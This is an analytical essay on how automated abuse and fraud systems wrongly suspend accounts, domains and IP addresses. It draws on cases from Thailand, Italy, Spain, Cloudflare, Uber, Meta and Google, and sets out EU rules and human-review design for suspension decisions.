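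Fear spread well beyond the people with frozen accounts, a harm that is missed when freezes are assessed one account at a time. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) described customers queuing at cash machines and food stalls putting up signs refusing transfers and QR payments. A durian and seafood vendor in Khon Kaen said that 70–80% of her sales came by bank transfer and that a freeze would leave her unable to buy stock. The central bank later confirmed that the freezes had caused the unusual cash withdrawals in September 2025 and said that payments were back to normal by October, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

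Officials insisted that they had not frozen whole accounts. Wisit Wisitsora-at, the senior civil servant at the digital ministry, said the law suspended only the sum that came from a suspicious account and left the rest usable, while a full freeze required a formal seizure order (The Nation, *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure*, 2025). Yet customers described accounts that were completely locked, and some saw negative balances. Daranee's explanation partly reconciles the two versions. The police sometimes ordered a bank to hold more than the account contained, and the system then displayed a negative balance. A hold of 100,000 baht on an account containing 20,000 baht has the same effect as freezing the whole account.

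The more money a bank holds, the surer it must be that the vendor is part of the fraud. Suppose 860 disputed baht reach a vendor who earns 5,000 baht a day. Losing the use of that money for a week costs an innocent vendor 5% of it, or 43 baht, so holding only the 860 baht is worthwhile if the chance that the vendor is part of the fraud exceeds about 5%. Stopping all the vendor's trade for a week costs an innocent vendor 35,000 baht and can still recover only 860, so the threshold rises to about 98%.

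### The repair and what happened afterwards

On 15 September, Thai authorities announced changes to how banks freeze accounts, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Banks would hold only the disputed sum and unfreeze innocent customers' accounts within four hours, or at most one working day, instead of three to seven days. They would notify customers the same night by text message or in the banking app. Banks had two hours to check a case and return it to the hotline centre, and each notice had to state the exact amount held, according to Pattaya Mail's *Thailand fast-tracks relief for innocent citizens hit by frozen bank accounts*. A hold would lapse after seven days unless an authority issued a seizure order. The central bank also told banks not to freeze the same account again, according to MLex's *Thailand's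 central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025).

Officials reviewed just over 100 cases on 14 September and released 11. The Nation reported that most of the others had a direct link to the stolen money. But in Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* (2025), Daranee attributed the low number to "verification limitations". The fan seller also has a direct link to the stolen money, so such a link does not show that the other 90 or so account holders had done anything wrong.

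Press totals for the freezes vary widely. Tomas (2025), in *Thailand Banks Scramble to Unlock 3 Million Online Sellers’ Accounts*, reported 3 million, a total that would take 300 weeks to reach at 10,000 accounts a week. That figure almost certainly covers all the mule accounts that the central bank had acted against over several years, which the governor put at more than 2.8 million that same week. Most of those accounts did not belong to online sellers caught in September.

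By the digital ministry's separate count, authorities froze 1,183,326 accounts between November 2023 and the end of January 2026 (The Nation, 2026), or about 10,100 a week, so the September figure looks ordinary. This supports the officials' statement that there had been no significant increase in September. The central bank had said the day before that wider tracing was suspending more accounts, so the number may have risen from a quieter period. But the larger change was probably in who was affected. Freezing 10,000 accounts a week had caused no panic while most belonged to people who had lent or sold an account to a gang.

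Freezes and closures continued after the repair. Thailand closed over 351,000 mule accounts from October 2025 to June 2026, or about 9,000 a week, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). Thairath's *DE Ministry Cracks Down on Over 3.5 Million Horse Accounts* (2026) puts the central bank's running total at 3.56 million by the end of March 2026, with about 8 billion baht held. The central bank's total grew nearly three times as fast as the ministry's, so the two agencies are probably counting different things.

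The Thai central bank's fraud guidelines took effect on 17 December 2025. According to *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025), a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, banks must offer support around the clock, set clear timeframes for helping "customers affected by fraud" and report incidents that cause widespread customer damage. The quoted phrase fits scam victims better than merchants with frozen accounts, although a fair bank would apply it to both.

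The promise to hold only the disputed sum was kept less well than the promise of speed. In February 2026, fraudsters used the account numbers of a charity founded by the actress Panadda Wongpudi to win victims' trust. Police froze the charity's accounts and then her personal ones. A police commander said the measure covered every account linked to the same identity card and that innocent holders had to come forward and prove their innocence (Thairath's *Cyber Police Explain Account Freezing of Bum Panadda* (2026)). He also said the freeze had allowed the authorities to recover all the victims' money. Thairath's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds* (2026) reported in August that draft rules would go further and suspend a mule account owner's accounts at every bank, and freeze high-risk accounts before any victim complains.

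A person who has sold one account to a gang may well sell another, so there is a reasonable case for acting against all of that person's accounts. That case does not cover a charity whose account numbers a criminal has merely quoted, or a shop that has sold something. Rules published in March 2026 allow the authorities to remove innocent people from the list of those involved in technology crime, as Thairath's *Technology Crime Operation Center Announces Criteria for Listing Individuals and Legal Entities* (2026) reported, but only after an investigation.

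### Italy's Piracy Shield

A bank account usually has one owner, but thousands of unrelated websites can share a single IP address. Content delivery networks depend on shared addresses, and cheap web hosts use them to save money. Blocking a shared address because of one website also blocks all the others on it.

Italy's Piracy Shield made this mistake quickly and repeatedly. AGCOM, the communications regulator, runs the platform mainly to stop illegal streams of football matches. Companies that own broadcasting rights submit the IP addresses and domain names they want blocked, with evidence of the illegal stream, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. The platform stores the evidence, but neither AGCOM nor the provider checks it before the block, according to *90th Minute* by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues.

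Within a month of the launch in early 2024, a block on one address belonging to Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. There was no procedure for lifting a block until Parliament added one in October 2024. Providers have 30 minutes to impose a block, but AGCOM has up to five days to decide whether to lift it once the owner has shown that nothing illegal is going on. AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocked addresses, so owners had to work out for themselves why Italian visitors had disappeared. In 2025 it introduced a website where they can check one address at a time.

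On the evening of Saturday 19 October 2024, a rights holder submitted a Google address that Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and both services were blocked in Italy for several hours. The effects lasted through the next day because the servers that look up domain names store old answers for a while. The same delay applies when a registrar lifts a hold, so a domain reported as "restored in four hours" can be unreachable for longer for some visitors.

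Four days later AGCOM formally warned the sports broadcaster DAZN, an accredited reporter on the platform, to be more careful with its requests and evidence (AGCOM's *Diffida a DAZN e richiamo a tutti i soggetti obbligati* (2024)). One of its commissioners blamed the incident on an "erroneous report", according to TorrentFreak's *Google Victim Blamed For Piracy Shield Blunder, Warning Over Infiltration Risk*. The report was wrong, as some will be in any system that takes thousands of requests, but the platform accepted a Google address without checking it against a list of services that millions of people use.

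To measure the damage, Sommese and colleagues used a leaked list of blocked addresses, which they checked against AGCOM's website and an Italian internet provider's records. They then searched 262 million domain names and 1.8 billion more specific web names and found 7,114 that relied on the blocked addresses. That figure overstates the harm to lawful sites, because many of the names were dead or led to other streaming sites. Of the 1,931 that responded, the researchers confirmed by hand that 510 had nothing to do with streaming and 617 did, according to slides for the IETF, the internet's main standards body. *An Italian case study* (APNIC Blog, 2025) reports that for 72 of the 510, the only blocked address was the mail server's. Their websites worked in Italy, but e-mail sent to them from there may not have arrived.

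Of the 10,918 blocked addresses, 131 caused 508 of the confirmed cases. Releasing about 1% of the addresses would have removed nearly all the confirmed damage. Football matches last about two hours, but 98.6% of the addresses were still blocked in June 2025. Many of them were probably rented, and a block that outlasts the rental passes to the next customer. More than half of the blocked domain names had come off the list, but Sommese and colleagues think this happened because the platform was running out of space for new entries.

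### Blocks that end with the match

Spain's blocks on pirated football streams are limited in time but not in breadth. In December 2024, a Barcelona court ordered internet providers to block IP addresses associated with illegal streams of Spanish league matches. OONI, a non-profit that uses volunteers' devices to detect blocked websites, measured the effects between January and June 2026 in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. It found that most providers imposed the blocks shortly before a match and lifted them soon after.

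Even so, the blocks affected 554,507 of the 9.2 million domains that OONI tested, about 6%, at some point during the broadcasts. The affected sites included those of Amnesty International in Ireland, the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo. In most match hours, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected over 400,000 domains. The domain counts for the months before May are estimates, because OONI had not yet begun its regular scans.

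The number of affected domains per blocked address varied widely. Amazon's 4,286 blocked addresses averaged about three each, Cloudflare's 2,218 averaged about 226, and a single blocked address at the website builder Squarespace carried 18,592. A 2023 discussion paper by the EU's intellectual property office had recommended that such blocks exclude shared hosting and end with the event. Exempting Cloudflare's main network alone would have spared 90% of the affected domains. Pirates would then have a reason to move to that network, so the exemption works only if Cloudflare acts promptly against individual streams.

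### The report that switched off a storage service

A narrow measure is also safer because a mistake in applying it does less damage. On 6 February 2025, a Cloudflare employee handling a routine report of a phishing site on R2, the company's file storage service, disabled the gateway for all R2 requests instead of the one storage area in the report. All customer requests to R2 failed for 59 minutes, and several other Cloudflare products that use R2 also failed. Cloudflare lost some log records but no stored files (Cloudflare, 2025).

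Cloudflare's engineers needed 28 minutes to find the cause and another 31 to undo it. They had no direct way to reverse the action. The internal tool they tried first did not work because it depended on R2, so they had to find a team with deeper access. An abuse system with a button to disable something should have an equally simple button to restore it, and the restore button must not depend on anything the disable button can turn off. Operators should test the restore button regularly by suspending and restoring a name of their own.

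A person took this action, so having a person in the process is not enough. The abuse system could not recognise the company's own production accounts, and it let an employee handling one phishing report disable an entire product. Cloudflare blocked such actions against internal accounts and removed the option from the abuse team's screen while it built better safeguards. It then planned to require a second person's approval for unusual actions and to limit them to a smaller group of senior staff. It wanted to stop relying on training, which is sensible because even a trained person handling routine reports will eventually pick the wrong item.

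### Limits to build into the system

The same kinds of limits would help the invented registrar. Suppose a faulty update to its model raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. A scan would then flag 19,980 innocent names instead of 1,998. If the registrar suspended them all and restored each after four hours, at a cost of $100 an hour to each small site, the total loss would be about $8 million. Four hours is optimistic, because such an error would overwhelm the appeals desk.

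A trial run would catch this fault before it harmed anyone. The new version would assess real names and record which ones it would have suspended, without suspending any. On a random 1% of the registrar's names, the old model would flag about 39 and the faulty one about 219. Comparing totals would not expose the error if the new version flagged the same number of names but the wrong ones, so staff should also check a sample of the names on which the two versions disagree.

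A cap limits the damage when a fault gets through anyway. If the system can make only 50 automatic suspensions an hour and staff notice the problem within two hours, the update could suspend at most 100 names and cost small sites at most $40,000. When the system reaches the cap, it should stop, alert a person and queue the remaining cases by urgency.

A single cap for all names would also protect criminals. At 50 suspensions an hour, the phisher who registered 17,562 names in eight hours would keep the last of them for two weeks. The registrar can avoid this by applying the strict cap only to names older than a few months. In the example, 95% of the wrong flags fall on these older names, while most of the abuse is among the new ones. For a large batch of new names, one person can check a sample and approve suspending the whole group, since the names share a pattern and have few innocent users.

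A cap does not help when a single mistake can do serious harm, as in the Google Drive block, which needed only one entry. The system also needs a list of critical names that cannot be suspended without a second approval. A registrar's list should include its own domains, hospitals, public authorities, banks and large platforms. It should also include any domain that hosts the nameservers of other domains, because suspending it can take all of them offline. Software can find these nameserver domains in the registrar's own records and add them automatically, which is more reliable than asking employees to remember them.

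Such a list favours well-known organisations and will rarely include a small charity. Being listed should therefore lead only to a second look, never to an exemption, since criminals also publish phishing pages on large platforms. Counting the people who depend on each name would be fairer than relying on reputation. Other cases may need a person's approval for reasons besides reach.

Every hold should also have an expiry date. Some wrongly suspended customers never appeal, because they missed the notice, don't understand it or have given up. Without an expiry date they stay suspended indefinitely, like the innocent sites on Italy's blocked addresses. If a hold ends after seven days, a site losing $100 an hour can lose at most $16,800. To stop criminals from waiting out the week, the registrar can check the name again before the hold ends and renew the hold if it has evidence that the name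 is still dangerous, such as an unrepaired page or a holder who used a false identity. The expiry date would be meaningless if the software could renew holds without new evidence.

Software repositories offer a useful model for cases that are too dangerous to leave alone but too uncertain to justify deletion. PyPI, a repository of Python packages, can quarantine a suspected package. Nobody can install or change it during quarantine, but the files remain, and an administrator can restore the package if the suspicion was wrong. Deleting it at once could do more harm, because a criminal might claim the vacant name and publish malicious code that other people's programs would install. Quarantine still breaks any program that needs the package at that moment, so a repository should treat its most widely used packages as a registrar treats the names on its critical list.

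## Deciding which cases a person must approve

As the Cloudflare outage showed, a person can do as much damage as a badly tuned model. People are also the slowest and most expensive part of an abuse system, so an operator can't have a person review every decision and must choose which cases get reviewed, and at what point.

### Before the act, soon after it, or on appeal

With approval before suspension, software gathers the evidence and nothing happens to the customer until an employee agrees. With review soon after suspension, the software suspends at once and an employee checks the case within hours, whether or not the customer complains. With review on appeal, an employee looks only if the customer asks.

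Requiring a person's approval before a suspension protects the customer best, but a phishing page keeps collecting passwords while the case waits. Suspending first and reviewing soon afterwards stops the page at once, but an innocent customer stays offline until a reviewer reaches the case. That wait depends partly on what happens to holds that nobody has reviewed. If they continue, the operator saves money by letting the queue grow. If the system lifts each hold after four hours unless an employee has confirmed it, the operator has a reason to staff the review desk. Criminals could try to create so many cases that their holds lapse, but these cases mostly come in batches that one person can judge from a sample.

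Reviewing cases only on appeal is the cheapest option, but it misses everyone who never appeals. It suits small measures, such as hiding one comment or blocking new purchases for a day, as long as staff also check a random sample of cases that nobody appealed.

### Sorting the cases

Whether a person must approve a suspension depends on how much harm a mistake would cause, whether the operator can undo it, and the system's confidence in its decision. Harm and reversibility should come first, because a faulty model can give wrong decisions high confidence scores. Cutting off someone's income does severe harm even if it lasts only a few days, as when Bank of America's fraud filter froze cards that carried unemployment benefits.

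| Case | When a person decides |
|---|---|
| Deletion, permanent closure or anything else the operator can't undo | Before the act |
| Account through which someone earns a living or receives wages | Before the act |
| Whole domain of an established business | Before the act, with a second approval for names on the critical list |
| Whole domain or account, with a probability of abuse below the threshold for software | Before the act |
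| New domain name, with a probability above that threshold | Within four hours after the act, or the hold lapses |
| One post, one listing or one small payment | On appeal, plus a random sample |

The threshold for software to act without a person's approval is the break-even probability, with V counting only the harm that a phishing page does while the case waits for a reviewer. For an hour's wait, the threshold is 71% for the small site and 99% for the shop that would lose $20,000 in a four-hour outage. Few models can reliably reach 99% certainty about an established shop.

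A live phishing page on a hacked shop is the hardest case, because both the shop and its visitors lose money by the hour. The software can immediately warn the shop and send the evidence to the host, which may be able to delete the page, while it calls an employee to decide whether to hold the domain.

### Article 22 and the credit score

EU law settles some of these cases. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The prohibition applies even if the customer doesn't invoke it, as the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. The exceptions are explicit consent and necessity for a contract with the person, both listed by National Law Review, and authorisation by EU or national law. An operator that relies on consent or contract must still let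 the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, so a sole trader who loses a domain can rely on it if the loss is serious enough, but a limited company can't.

A company could try to get around the prohibition by having software produce a score and an employee approve the result. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. The agency calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sold the score to banks. It argued that it made no decision, since the bank chose whether to lend. But the court observed that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated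 decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

Under the ruling, a company that sells abuse scores may be legally making the decision itself if a score concerns an identifiable person and registrars or banks nearly always act on it. The court was considering credit scores, so how far the ruling applies beyond them is unsettled. For operators, the court's emphasis on practice means that a procedure giving an employee the final word counts for little if the employee almost never departs from the score.

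### The drivers Uber removed

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In the case most like a suspension, Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a record of the ruling, the drivers lost a significant part of their income and had no personal contact with the company. They asked for the information that the GDPR entitles people to receive about automated decisions they are subject to.

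Uber argued that people had made the decisions to close accounts. Its software flagged signs of fraud, and employees of a risk team in Kraków examined them and had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court had accepted this argument, but the appeal court rejected it and called the review "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. Uber had not shown that the employees were qualified to judge the cases and able to change the outcome, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* concludes that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to alter the decision.

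According to Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers in the case, and it rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding the relevant explanation. The ruling entitled those three to information, but it did not restore any of the drivers' accounts or find that they were innocent. Uber then gave two drivers too little information, and in October 2023 a district court held that it owed €584,000 in penalties, according to the drivers' union ADCU.

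Uber's specialist team, written procedure and use of more than one reviewer look respectable on paper. An abuse desk in another country where two employees approve each flag would look much the same, but the second approval adds very little if both employees see the same summary.

The drivers in the Ola case asked about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the allocation of rides, according to WageIndicator. The court also treated the calculation of fraud scores as automated decision-making. An operator that lets a risk score determine how it treats a customer may therefore have an Article 22 problem before it suspends anyone.

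### A human decision for platform workers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), goes further than the GDPR for people who find work through an app. Under Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate such a person's account "shall be taken by a human being". The article makes no exception for consent, contract terms, short suspensions or emergencies. A delivery company that receives a report of an assault at 2 a.m. therefore needs an employee on duty who can act on it, because software may not block the courier even until morning.

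The directive also avoids the argument about the word "solely", because workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or merely supported. They get a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the decision. The company must give written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect. If workers ask for a review, the company must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

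The company must reply within two weeks of the request, but it must correct any mistake within two weeks of the original decision. A courier who asks on the tenth day after the decision may get an answer on the twenty-fourth, ten days after the deadline for correction. Even two weeks is a long time without work for someone paid by the delivery.

Article 10 also requires companies to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people must have the training and authority to override a decision, and companies may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Every two years, companies must evaluate how the decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

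But those guarantees cover the staff who oversee and evaluate the system. The article requires only that a human being take the suspension decision. A company could try to satisfy it with the kind of review that failed in Amsterdam, so national legislators and courts will probably have to add a similar test. The directive covers ride-hailing, delivery, cleaning and small online tasks, but not platforms for renting out homes or reselling goods, so a marketplace seller has to rely on the Digital Services Act and Article 22.

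### Attempts to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to an automated decision with a list of conditions under which a company may take one. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

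The Commission also wanted to settle what "necessary" for a contract means. Opponents of automatic suspensions can now argue that software was never necessary, since an employee could have made the same decision. The Commission's text would have ruled that argument out. Member states took a middle course in the spring of 2026. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), restored the structure of a prohibition and moved the clarification to a recital. The June draft in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) also kept the Commission's proposal that a company with several equally effective automated options should use the least intrusive one. For a registrar, that would favour putting one domain name on hold over locking an account.

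Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets the move to a recital, which guides interpretation but doesn't bind like an article, and complains that it leaves the details to data protection regulators. That description is fair, but whether the result is bad depends on how often companies would use a clearer permission to remove people from decisions where human judgment is useful.

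None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and Parliament expects to have its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The two cannot negotiate until then, so a system that goes live this winter must comply with Article 22 as it stands.

### How well people check machines

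All these rules rely on a human reviewer to notice when a machine's decision is wrong. Psychologists have doubted that people will since the first cockpit computers, and they use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale for suspected cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

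Recognising a fake bank page is easier than judging a cancer scan, so an abuse desk should do better than this. The two tasks are otherwise similar. In both, a trained professional sees a usually reliable suggestion next to the raw evidence and can reject it.

Reviewers may be swayed as much by a person's advice as by a machine's. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with about 2,850 participants in total, including civil servants. Participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that replacing the model's score with a colleague's note would bias the reviewer just as much, and that it would be better to hide both until the reviewer has formed a view.

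In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. In Green's view, the policies also do harm, because they make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and vendors blame the employee overseeing them. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review before the agency adopts it.

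Green was writing about governments, and a registrar has no electorate to review its plans, but the demand for evidence is easy to apply to private operators. An operator that relies on its reviewers to catch the model's mistakes should know what share of those mistakes they catch.

That share changes the sorting rule. The threshold of 71% for the small site assumed a reviewer who catches every mistake. If reviewers catch only a share c of them, waiting spares innocent customers only c × W, where W is the harm of a wrongful suspension, and the software should go first when

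p > cW / (V + cW).

With c at 20%, as with the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold for the small site falls to 32%. That is below the "more likely than not" minimum for software to act, so in any case where software may act, waiting an hour for such a reviewer does more harm than good. For the shop, the threshold falls only to 96%, because even a poor check is worth an hour's delay when a mistake costs $20,000. The formula leaves out real phishing pages that a reviewer wrongly clears, and counting them would further weaken the case for using a poor reviewer.

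### When the model is better than the reviewer

Meta, by contrast, announced in March 2026 that AI would do more of the work of identifying accounts that break its rules and handling appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesman said Meta's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations.

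Research on joint decisions also supports the sceptics. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI alone outperformed the person, adding the person tended to lower performance. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and suspending an account is a decision. If the model judges pages better than the reviewers do, letting them overrule it at will may cause more wrongful suspensions as well as more delay.

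But an operator can't tell from a lower average error rate which customers the errors affect. If staff would have wrongly banned 1,000 accounts in some period, a tool with 13% fewer such mistakes would still wrongly ban 870. Those customers need a person who can find out what the tool got wrong, because a second run of a similar model on the same material will often repeat the mistake. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers, lost an appeal after a week and received a reply that allowed no further review. Meta pointed out that its older tools had banned the accounts in the press reports, so these cases don't show how accurate the new tools are, but they do show what customers face when no person answers. The DSA bars larger platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

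Some facts are also missing from the material given to the model. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run a Juneteenth celebration group for 17 years, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Even if a model classified such material perfectly, Meta might still punish the wrong person. An employee could have checked recent logins, phoned her or asked for documents, and weighed her response.

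This suggests that the reviewer should do different work from the model. The model can judge whether a page imitates a bank, while the reviewer should establish whether the customer is responsible, whether the model has misunderstood the situation and who else a suspension would harm. Software can collect some of this information too, but a reviewer who must ask the customer a question before closing an account at least can't approve the case by reflex.

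### The reviewers' workload

The number of cases an operator can have people check depends on its staffing. Suppose the hypothetical registrar's model produces 1,000 new flags a day and a careful check takes six minutes. Checking them all takes 100 hours. If a reviewer can spend 6.5 hours of a working day on cases, the registrar needs 16 reviewers every day. Covering weekends as well would take 23 employees working five days a week, before allowing for holidays and illness.

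If a registrar sends every case to its only two reviewers, they have 47 seconds for each, which is only enough time to read a score and press a button. Management could still report that a person had approved every suspension, but the Amsterdam court found human approval in that situation to be a symbolic act.

Sending only the riskiest tenth to people cuts the work to ten hours, or two reviewers. The registrar can find that tenth using its existing split between its newest names and older ones. By the earlier figures, about 464 of the 1,000 flags concern the newest names and are right 95% of the time. The other 536 concern older names and are right only 9% of the time, so the software is not allowed to suspend them itself. Suppose it opens each of those 536 sites from several countries and finds nothing suspicious on 436. It schedules those for another check the next day and sends the remaining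 100 to a person for approval.

But two reviewers are enough only for the cases that need approval before suspension. The software has already suspended the 464 new names, and each needs a check soon afterwards that takes as long as prior approval. These checks add 46 hours and bring the total to nine reviewers. If three-quarters of the new names can be grouped into batches that one person can approve from a sample, 116 individual cases remain. Together with the 100 older names, they take under 22 hours, or four reviewers a day, plus a little time for the samples.

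Having four reviewers on duty each day, seven days a week, takes six employees. That is about the minimum for keeping the desk open around the clock, since covering one seat for three eight-hour shifts a day takes at least five people. A registrar with 50 flags a day therefore needs nearly the same team as one with 500 if it wants a person available at 3 a.m. Smaller companies will have to share a desk, pay someone to be on call, or let fewer measures take effect at night.

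### What makes a sign-off count

A reviewer's approval is only meaningful if the reviewer can realistically refuse. Many operators would make refusing harder without forbidding it, for example by letting a reviewer suspend a domain name alone but requiring a supervisor's agreement to leave it online. Reviewers also quickly notice that they are more likely to be blamed for refusing. If they clear a phishing page, the bank complains, but the owner of a wrongly suspended hobby site may never write in. The Platform Work Directive protects overseers from dismissal and discipline, which would be a sensible rule for any abuse desk. Managers should also discuss wrongful suspensions as often as missed phishing.

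The reviewer also needs the raw evidence in the case file, because the model's summary leaves out whatever the model missed. The screen should show the score only after the reviewer has recorded a first judgment. If the judgment and the score disagree, the reviewer can look again, and a second person can settle cases that remain doubtful. This takes longer than confirming a suggestion, so the six minutes have to allow for it.

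Managers should treat short review times as a warning sign, but should not set a target for time per case. If opening the page takes 30 seconds and the median approval takes 20, reviewers are approving many cases without reading the evidence. A minimum time enforced by the software would achieve little, since reviewers can wait without reading.

The share of flags that a reviewer approves needs the same care. A good reviewer will approve nearly all of an accurate model's flags, even though a high share looks bad after the SCHUFA ruling. Among the 464 new names, a careful team should refuse about 25. Among the 100 older names, at most 49 can be abusive, because the model caught only 49 among all 536. A reviewer who approves 95 of those 100 is wrong on at least 46.

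For most queues an operator won't know the right answers in advance, so it has to plant test cases to check its reviewers. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of harmless bags. An abuse desk can mix in old cases whose outcome it knows, including innocent sites that an earlier model flagged and some real phishing pages, so that reviewers can't pass by refusing every suspension. The system must recognise planted cases so that approving one doesn't suspend a real customer.

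Two planted cases among the 65 that a reviewer handles in a day take up about 3% of the reviewer's time and provide 40 tests over a month of 20 working days. If the reviewer gets eight wrong, the true error rate could be from about 10% to 35%. That is precise enough to identify someone who approves everything, but not to rank colleagues. The operator can pool the innocent planted cases across the team to estimate c in the formula, the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. It can then use its own figures to decide which cases are worth delaying for a person to review.

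Finally, the reviewer should write the reason for each decision in a sentence that names a fact, such as "the form sends card numbers to a different domain". A menu with "phishing confirmed" already selected records only that someone clicked. Writing a reason takes perhaps half a minute, and an operator in Uber's position would need these written reasons to persuade a court that its employees had judged the cases themselves.

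## Telling the account holder what was done and why

The message to the customer should also include the reviewer's written reason. Without it, customers have to guess what to deny if they are innocent, or what to repair if they were hacked. Meta alone disables billions of accounts a year, according to McConnell's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, so software has to write most notices. The software can draw on the case file, and the operator can program the system to block a suspension until every field the notice needs is filled. The form notice for the 73 domains did not specify the type of abuse, so this check would have stopped it.

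### What a usable notice contains

A customer needs to know which rule was broken, what act or item broke it, what the evidence is, whether software made the decision, what measure was taken and when it ends, and how to appeal. Article 17 of the DSA, which sets out what hosts must include in the statement of reasons they must give customers, touches on all of these.

| Part of the notice | What the customer can do with it | What Article 17 requires |
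|---|---|---|
| Rule | Check whether it applies | The law or the clause of the terms, and why the material breaches it |
| Act or item | Find it and fix it | The facts and circumstances behind the decision |
| Evidence | Contest it | Where relevant, whether a report or the host's own search led to the decision |
| Role of software | Point out what a machine could have missed | Any use of automated means to find the material or to decide |
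| Measure and end date | Warn buyers, reroute e-mail, plan | The type of restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration |
| Appeal | Get the service back | The available complaint procedure, dispute body and courts |

The article is weakest on evidence, because a host must describe the facts it relied on but need not attach the screenshot or the report. The description must still be as precise as the host can reasonably make it, and it must allow the customer to use the remedies in practice. A host that wrote only "phishing" would fail that test, because the customer could not tell which page to defend.

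Article 17 applies even when a host only ranks a post lower, but the host must be objecting to something the customer provided. A host that closes an account only because it suspects a bot opened it could argue that it owes no statement of reasons.

The exceptions for customers without known contact details, for spam and for official orders are mostly sensible, but the spam exception carries a risk. The preamble links it to manipulation of the service by means such as bots or fake accounts, and the host itself decides who is a bot. An honest customer whom the software misclassifies therefore loses the explanation that would have exposed the error. A host that can safely send a notice to suspected spammers should do so.

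A notice must also reach the customer. Email to an address at the suspended domain will not arrive once the hold takes effect, so the registrar should use a second address or a text message. If a thief may have taken over the account, the registrar should use the contact details from before the takeover. Criminals send fake suspension notices to steal passwords, so a real notice should not contain a login link, and the customer should be able to find the same text on the operator's own site.

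### Google's mistake of November 2026

On 28 November 2026, Noah Dunnagan, an engineer at the startup Railway, posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account, which he had opened himself a few years earlier. Google's notice said that the account violated its policies and "might have been created by a computer program or a bot", according to Ammon News' *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reported that Google also claimed the bot had made or used the account alongside several others. An account that stays disabled for a year may become eligible for deletion.

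The notice gave a reason, but the account holder could not check it, so he suspected another. The ban had come while he was completing an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app, and he thought the two might be connected. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that millions of people saw the post about the ban, and that many developers took it as proof that they could lose their e-mail and photographs by subscribing to Google's AI. One programmer said it would be months before he considered a Google model again.

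Google restored the account within a day. On 30 November it called the suspension "a mistake on our part" that had nothing to do with AI usage, and blamed automated systems that look for signs of hijacking or abuse. Dunnagan later confirmed that the trigger was a gift trial he had activated after long inactivity, according to InternetUA's *Google розширює відновлення акаунтів через SMS* (2026).

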